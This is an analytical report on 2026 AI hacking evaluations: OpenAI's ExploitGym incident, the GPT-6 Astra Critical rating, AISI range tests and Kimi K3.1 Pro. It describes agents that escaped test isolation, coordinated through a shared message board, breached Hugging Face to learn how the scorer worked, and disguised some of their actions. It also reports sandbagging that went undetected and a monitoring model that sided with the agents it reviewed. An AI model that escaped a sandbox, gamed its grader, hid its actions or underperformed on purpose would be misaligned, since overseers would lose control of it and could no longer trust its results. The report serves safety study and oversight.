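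Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency considers most dangerous. But the government could keep the test questions classified and still publish which kinds of models it reviews, how long a review may last and how a company can challenge the result.

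## The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026: a cyber test that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI was running it to find out how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need.

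Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

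### The course of events

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. On 8 July, some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others.

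The agents also reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in supporting software. On 10 July, one found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's production servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release that week.

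Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had run commands on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence that they tampered with public models. It attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until 20 July. In the meantime, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

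OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of the messages, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages, and then restarted the tests.

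### What the agents were after

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent must use cannot give it control of the target. OpenAI's set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. They soon worked out the correct answers without attacking their targets, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive.

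The two motives overlap. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Even so, Wijk and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because many agents had already concluded that their task had no solution. On their reading, better protection for the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

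OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to fool, so they could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed. The incident therefore also casts doubt on the scores. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the 898 tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, cannot be solved by the intended route, yet only 198 had gone unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models had passed some of these tasks in ways that the test was not supposed to reward.

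In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

### What remains unknown

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes most of the early warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Wijk and colleagues also had no mandate to examine how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal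 that was important to their conclusions.

The evidence was hard to interpret. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They found Sol adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had disguised, although every case the investigators found was a small trial.

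A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Most of these agents probably never submitted an answer, so nobody knows what they would have done with anything they learned about the scorer.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and in rare cases for communicating without permission. Both the cheating and the more serious kind of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI has the data to know whether it is right, but no outsider has checked it.

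### Why stronger models are harder to test safely

Many of the conditions that made this test informative also made it dangerous. To bring out the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off its production classifiers, set very hard tasks and let some agents work for days, far longer than its products allow. Agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to end up on the message board.

Running more agents increases the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If agents can share what they find, the others can then use the same way out.

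A test environment also has to contain abilities that the test has not yet measured. A properly configured, up-to-date environment had contained an early Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its own environment too, but agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The ability to find such flaws is among those these tests measure, so sound configuration and timely updates are no longer enough.

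OpenAI says its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT instructions and supporting software made models more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding infrastructure. These protections help customers but are of little use in capability tests, because they could hide the ability that testers want to measure.

Monitoring is more promising because it doesn't change what the model can do during a test. OpenAI already had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That comparison favours the current system, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and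 on 27 June the staff had let the run continue.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights and disabled ExploitGym internally. ExploitGym now has a revised version that runs offline, which removes one reason to connect a test to other systems. But the July agents were not supposed to have internet access either, so an offline test is safe only if every service around it is also offline.

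The incident also led to the two-week pause in frontier training. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run it had kept on hold, now under new security requirements. The security work helped delay Astra's release.

High-risk code now has to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than any technical change, because it makes pausing the default.

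Astra models must now also pass alignment tests, which check their behaviour, before staff can use them, and then go through a period of restricted use. These tests come after the training and evaluation runs, where the July incident arose, so those runs still depend on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken.

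### A test built from the incident

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the secret in surrounding systems that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching this copy was about as hard as solving one of the easier tasks. With cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the off-limits systems in 56% of runs (55.4% in the system card). Astra did so in none of its runs and solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

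Sol's result is the more informative of the two because it shows that a model already on sale had the same tendency as the experimental one, and that the safeguards around it were needed to restrain it.

Astra's zero is harder to interpret. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate this test, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. The result is therefore some evidence that Astra applied this general training to a new case. But the test has only two planted targets and one kind of task, and like a regression test for old jailbreaks, it mainly checks for a failure the developer already knows about. OpenAI says the result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

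AISI got a different result when it put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Its actions included creating false identities to get malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but a developer cannot foresee every boundary it will need to state.

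Astra often reasoned that AISI's environment might be a simulation, so its behaviour there may overstate what it would do on a real network. Awareness of a test can also make a model look better than it is. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at the highest effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

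### Consequences outside OpenAI

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

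In July, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" for Claude Opus 5. It has since raised its assessment to low. OpenAI's incident may not be the only reason. According to METR, Anthropic had reported similar cases of its own, in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

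OpenAI had given much of its account in August. In its technical report, it describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" that included impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. OpenAI stresses that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that the models were not running under the conditions its customers use. It also concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

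A developer can foresee that a model will look for a way out without knowing which one it will find. This weakens OpenAI's best argument, that nobody could have named the unknown flaws in advance. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked an ExploitGym run to the improvised message board and to attempts to reach other systems. By 5 July, they had found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the response did not understand what the agents' messages meant. It blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests two days later.

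## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: release at the highest cyber risk level

OpenAI had not yet published its account of the Hugging Face break-in when early tests of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, raised concerns about the model's hacking ability. On the evening of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, the highest level on its scale. It announced this the next day, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model to the public on 3 September.

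### The definition and the dates

OpenAI rates a model as Critical for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws on its own and turn them into exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A hardened system has extra defences, so a single flaw is seldom enough to break in.

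The High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The line between the two levels therefore depends partly on how well defended a target must be to count as hardened, but the definition includes no standard for this.

On 7 August, although it had only a few days of test results, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training and tests. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier tests. Outside laboratories running these tests need isolation at least as good as OpenAI's, which had failed in July.

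By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical level, which it had earlier been unable to rule out. The change had little practical effect, because the company had been tightening its protections since early August. Its framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI set the standard, built the protections and judged them sufficient within 27 days of its first announcement. It says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to do this, but it did not disclose the original launch plan, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

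### Protections during development and after release

The Critical rating required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra. It also had to guard against Astra taking harmful actions without being asked, a danger that exists inside the company too.

During development, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. Monitors read the full record of what the model did whenever it used tools. They could alert staff who had the authority to stop the work.

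OpenAI based its planning for misuse after release on three catastrophes: a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage. Each would take many steps, and a user could spread harmless-looking steps over several sessions or accounts, so OpenAI looks at patterns of activity as well as single requests. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, Astra refuses most work that could be used for either defence or attack.

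The model's own refusals did not improve on every test. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, Astra scored 0.970 on hacking requests from real conversations, slightly below the 0.983 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the more realistic of OpenAI's simulated agent tasks, it scored 0.997, compared with Sol's 0.985. These averages exclude the classifiers, which also have to withstand jailbreaks.

The main addition is a monitor for Astra's own conduct, modelled on the one OpenAI uses internally. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause or end a conversation if Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions. For some requests from customers' own software, however, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause Astra automatically. OpenAI also warns that Astra may take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes.

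OpenAI opened access to Astra's hacking abilities in stages. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public could use Astra at launch for defensive tasks such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked exploit creation. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first. OpenAI's trusted-access programme, Daybreak, would then extend them to vetted defenders at a level called Daybreak Blue.

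OpenAI's tests show that what Astra will do depends heavily on the user's access level. On tasks that called for an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, its completion rate was 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised attack testing, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests, many of which go beyond what Daybreak Blue is meant to allow. The public therefore largely lacks access to the capabilities that justified the Critical rating, provided that the safeguards hold and OpenAI vets its Daybreak users well.

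On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a stronger version specialised for security in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected customers in a stricter programme, Daybreak Red. In OpenAI's tests, the model built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software.

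### Harder tests

OpenAI used to test for High hacking ability with its own capture-the-flag puzzles and with CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued software flaws. It retired both before Astra's release because recent models had saturated them. The replacement tests measure different parts of an attacker's work.

| Test | What the model must do | How OpenAI scores it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
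|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Five attempts per flaw, with partial credit for 16 stages | – | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | The same, for 20 flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | Full control only | – | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox (183 flaws) | Must trigger the right flaw for the right reason | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
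| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's engine and the Linux kernel | All or nothing | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs behave without their source code | All six objectives, within four attempts | 68.7% | – | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind that isolates AI agents (22 targets) | Must retrieve a protected secret | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

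GPT-6 Sol is the cheaper model that OpenAI released on 22 September and rated High. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central.

SRE-Bench, which was new to OpenAI's system cards, uses 19 privately developed programs so that no model could have seen and memorised them. Astra still solved about 260 of the 262 challenges, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in its successor.

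ExploitGym appears to leave far more room for improvement, but perhaps less than Astra's score suggests. Its developers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks in an earlier version were impossible. If that is also true of the revised version, the highest possible score is 60–70%, and Astra has already solved between three-fifths and seven-tenths of the solvable tasks. The revised version may have fewer impossible tasks, which would leave Astra more room to improve.

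Grading has also become harder. SEC-bench Pro's public grader did not reliably distinguish crashes caused by the intended flaw from other crashes. OpenAI added a second AI agent that traces the cause of each crash, and reported the improvement to the test's maintainer. As tasks become more complex, developers increasingly need capable models to grade them, and those models' grading errors can be mistaken for changes in the tested model's ability.

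Some of these tests do not separate a Critical model from a High one. On SEC-bench Pro, Astra is only about six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and part of Sol's score comes from using more computing power. The difference is much clearer on Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's maintainers, and on the newer ExploitBench flaws, where Astra scored nearly six times as high as GPT-6 Sol. Both tests require the model to solve problems whose answers it could not have learned, as does the Critical definition.

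### How much of the perfect score was memory?

OpenAI built the newer set because it suspected contamination, meaning that a test's answers appear in a model's training data. All 20 flaws in the newer set became public after Astra's training data cutoff.

Astra scored 100% on the original set and 31.5% on the new set. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 39.0% for the new set and uses the gap from 100% to measure how much the age of the flaws matters. The two scores for the new set may come from different settings. More importantly, neither is directly comparable with the 100%.

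On the original test, a model gets full credit for a flaw if it takes complete control in any of five attempts. The score on the newer set appears to be an average over single attempts, because 31.5% of 20 flaws is 6.3, not a whole number. If Astra had a 31.5% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.685⁵, or about 85%. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and Astra would fail repeatedly on those. The difference in scoring could still explain much of the fall in score.

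Contamination probably explains some of the rest, and the newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI could separate these causes by scoring both sets the same way and comparing flaws of similar difficulty. While working on the newer test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is evidence that it wasn't relying on memory alone.

This remedy for contamination soon stops working. The 20 flaws are now public, so more recent training data may include descriptions of them. OpenAI would need a new set of flaws for each generation of models, and would have to run older models on the new set to compare generations.

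### Trials on a real browser and operating system

The strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from trials on widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents at the highest effort setting. Security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. In ordinary security work, a human researcher usually tells an AI assistant where to look and stops it from pursuing dead ends, so these trials were a stricter test of autonomy.

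In the browser trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it did so in another 12 hours. The adapted exploit got past the browser's sandbox, which is meant to keep a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer.

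In the other trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's 1 September post, the model combined several flaws, but according to the system card, it used one of the flaws it found. OpenAI has not named the products while their makers prepare fixes, so outsiders cannot check these details.

These trials are closer to the Critical definition than any of the benchmarks, because the targets were real and the flaws unknown. They were also expensive. The browser trial alone used up to 64 agents for 41 hours, or up to about 2,600 agent-hours. A criminal group might not afford this, but a state could, and the cost of a given result has been falling with each generation of models.

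### Does Irregular's evidence fit?

OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security laboratory that tests advanced AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, describes a sharp rise in ability but no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

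| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The predicted difficulties don't match these models' results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite group may be an exception, since neither model solved any of its seven challenges, but that is a very small sample. If the challenges were independent trials, a model with a 35% success rate would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

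Irregular's browser result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. In Irregular's test, Astra took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the sandbox was switched off. In ordinary use, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Astra escaped a sandbox in OpenAI's trial. The browsers may have been different, and OpenAI allowed a great deal of time and many agents. If Irregular's runs were smaller, Astra's failures in them show what it could do with less time or fewer agents, and its successes in OpenAI's trial are closer to its full ability.

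The published evidence is mixed on whether Astra meets the first condition for Critical. OpenAI showed that Astra could work alone and defeat two hardened targets. Irregular also reported previously unknown flaws in phones and a widely used database system. Together, these findings make it plausible that Astra can defeat many systems, but not many fully hardened ones. The evidence therefore falls short of a strict reading of the condition, which covers "all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's own summary of the threshold is easier to meet because it refers only to "many well-protected systems".

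The evidence for the second condition was even weaker in September. In Irregular's simulated operations, which require a model to plan an attack and recover from setbacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. But its success rate at evading detection was 52%, about the same as Sol's 51%. An attacker on a hardened network usually has to go unnoticed until the attack is finished, so this weakness matters in a whole operation even if the model's exploits are excellent.

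OpenAI still seems right to have acted on the rating. Two successes against real products are hard to dismiss, and a company that waited until a model defeated every hardened target would apply its strongest protections too late. But OpenAI would have described its evidence more accurately by keeping its August wording, that it could not rule out the Critical level.

Astra could also underperform on tests when asked to, and this could not be reliably detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the launch. It barely weakens a finding that Astra is dangerous, but it would matter a great deal if a company relied on similar scores to judge a model safe.

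### Why Claude Mythos 5.1 has a lower label

In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on its Firefox test, and kept the model in the lower of its two tiers for hacking. The published results don't support the conclusion that Astra was the more dangerous model, despite its higher risk label.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
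|---|---|---|
| Label | Critical, the higher of two levels | Lower of two tiers |
| Where the line lies | New exploits for many hardened systems, or a complete new attack, without human help | Whether large attacks still depend on people |
| Reported ExploitBench result | 100%, with up to five attempts per flaw | Full exploits in 222 of 410 single runs |
| Who can use it to build exploits | Vetted Daybreak users | Vetted partners |

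Much of the difference comes from how the two companies define their levels. A model that finds flaws and builds exploits without help, but needs people to run a large attack, could be Critical under OpenAI's first condition and still belong in Anthropic's lower tier. By April, Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. It arguably came close to meeting OpenAI's first condition five months before Astra, although Anthropic had no Critical level.

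The 98% score on the Firefox test is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the test starts from known crashes and leaves out the browser's sandbox. It shows that Mythos 5.1 is extremely reliable at one stage of an attack, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform against hardened targets. Anthropic could reasonably give the score limited weight when deciding on a tier.

Most of the apparent gap between Astra and Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench comes from differences in scoring. Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 54% of runs. If its chance were the same for every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 98% of the time, close to Astra's perfect score. Its successes are probably concentrated on the easier flaws, which would lower that figure, but OpenAI's method would also give it partial credit for flaws it didn't fully exploit. Ranking the two models would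 require running them with the same budget and scoring.

Fast progress on ExploitBench has made such comparisons more urgent. When NIST used it to evaluate the Chinese model Kimi K3 earlier in 2026, the most capable comparison models took full control on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Despite the different labels, the two companies made similar decisions. Both sold their strongest model to the public with exploit building blocked, and gave vetted users fewer restrictions. The label matters more inside the company, because OpenAI's rating required safeguards during development, while Anthropic's scaling policy has no hacking threshold that would do the same. Governments and customers assessing how dangerous a model is should therefore compare test conditions and access terms before comparing labels.

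### GPT-6.2 Astra and the range called Zero Energy

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that both new models meet the Critical threshold for hacking, the highest rating. In September, OpenAI had released only its flagship, Astra, at that level and had rated the cheaper GPT-6 Sol as High.

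GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. He notes that OpenAI had to adjust the models' refusals after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

The best evidence on whole attacks came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December. AISI had built a new simulated company network, Zero Energy, to succeed The Last Ones, a weakly defended network that Mythos Preview was the first model to defeat, in April. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Zero Energy's security design had been reviewed and that the network had no intentionally planted way in. A model can therefore succeed only by finding a route the designers did not know about.

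In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models defeated the range the first time the institute used it.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
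|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate is at least about 78%, at 95% confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may slightly overstate its ability because it excludes runs that did not finish.

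AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in its setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The absence of a security team is the more serious limitation, because Irregular had found little progress in evasion. The error is less troubling if it was present for every model, because GPT-5.6 Sol still failed each time.

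According to Constantin, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They fill the largest gap in the September evidence, because Zero Energy tests a complete operation against a defended network. But they came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, just before its launch, and published the results two weeks after the launch.

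The range took five months of specialist work to build, but it no longer separates the strongest models by whether they succeed. How quickly this happened is as important as the result. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Time and cost still separate the models, and on both measures GPT-6.2 Astra was more than two and a half times as efficient as its predecessor.

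OpenAI's own scale has a similar problem because it has no level above Critical. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra all have the same rating although their abilities differ. The move from High to Critical automatically triggered stronger protections, but a further advance would not.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and did not publicly name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own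 switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

None of the hacking tests in Astra's system card was designed to measure this ability. They measure whether a model can find or exploit mistakes in a program. A program can implement an algorithm perfectly and still be insecure if the mathematics behind the algorithm is weak. The companies learned of a dangerous ability by seeing a model use it, and they had no threshold or established score for judging how close models had been to having it.

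The usual disclosure process is also poorly suited to flaws in algorithms. When Astra found a flaw in a browser, OpenAI could report it to one maintainer, wait for a patch and publish the details later. An algorithm may be built into many products with different owners, all of whom may have to replace it. The details of a flaw could therefore stay secret for much longer than the 90 days that maintainers customarily get.

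Withholding the methods is justified while people still depend on the affected algorithms. But a system card is supposed to let outsiders judge a developer's reasons for releasing a model, and here the most important result may be one the developer cannot publish. A government agency can check such a finding without publishing it, as the British confirmation shows. Agencies would help more if they also examined the release decision, because the public can know that a weakness is real and still not know whether the safeguards on the model that found it are adequate.

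## Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026: tests for models whose weights are published

OpenAI could sell Astra, which it rated Critical, because the model runs on the company's own servers, where classifiers, monitors and account checks limit what each user can do. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run them privately and modify them, and the developer cannot fix or recall those copies. When Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online, its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, could correct later versions but not the copies people already had.

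The developer of a closed model can release it despite an alarming test score if it trusts its safeguards. A developer that publishes weights has to assume that some users will get past any safeguards built into the model, so it has to base its release decision on what the model can do after other people have modified it. Moonshot tried to reduce the dangerous ability itself in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

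### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The launch post on its Kimi blog describes it as a version of K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the post's section on hacking, which reports that the model steadily improved at finding and exploiting flaws as this later training continued. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the later training. Before publishing the weights, it removed security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

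Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of exploit building. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must find a way to run arbitrary code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for two other open-weight models.

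| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Developers rarely publish a comparison of the same model with and without a protection, and Maier suggests that others should report one too.

### What a drop of 9.5 points achieves

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves about four in five. The removal reversed only about a sixth of the 57.2-point gain over K3 that K3.1 Pro's new training would otherwise have produced.

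An attacker could also make up the difference by trying more often. Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro three attempts at each task. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.81, so *p* is about 43%. Five attempts would then succeed about 94% of the time, more often than the unfiltered version did with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the extra attempts would help less, but they would probably still cost an attacker little.

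Some of the drop may be due to chance. All four scores in the table match whole numbers of tasks solved on a 21-task test (7, 17, 18 and 19). If Moonshot used 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, and two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. The test may be larger, but it would need roughly 100 tasks for a drop of this size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

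Removing data protects against jailbreaks better than refusal training does, because a jailbreak can't draw out knowledge the model never acquired. It protects less against someone who can train the model further. The 90.5% version shows what the same base model can reach, so its score is a better guide to the worst case than the 81% Moonshot reports for the released model.

### What outsiders found after publication

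Nobody outside Moonshot had checked these figures at launch. Maier's summary of the post covers benchmark gains and the hacking section but mentions no tests of biology or jailbreak resistance.

Outside researchers soon tested the safeguards. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they bypassed its safeguards. These rates measure how often the model complied, not whether its help would work.

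The UK institute then tested K3.1 Pro's ability on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed about equally on these networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run K3.1 Pro.

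AISI's result also suggests that Moonshot's test was too narrow. Attacking a whole network takes exploits, but it also takes planning and recovering from mistakes, which are general skills that Moonshot had worked to improve. Removing security material would probably affect these general skills less than it affected exploit building.

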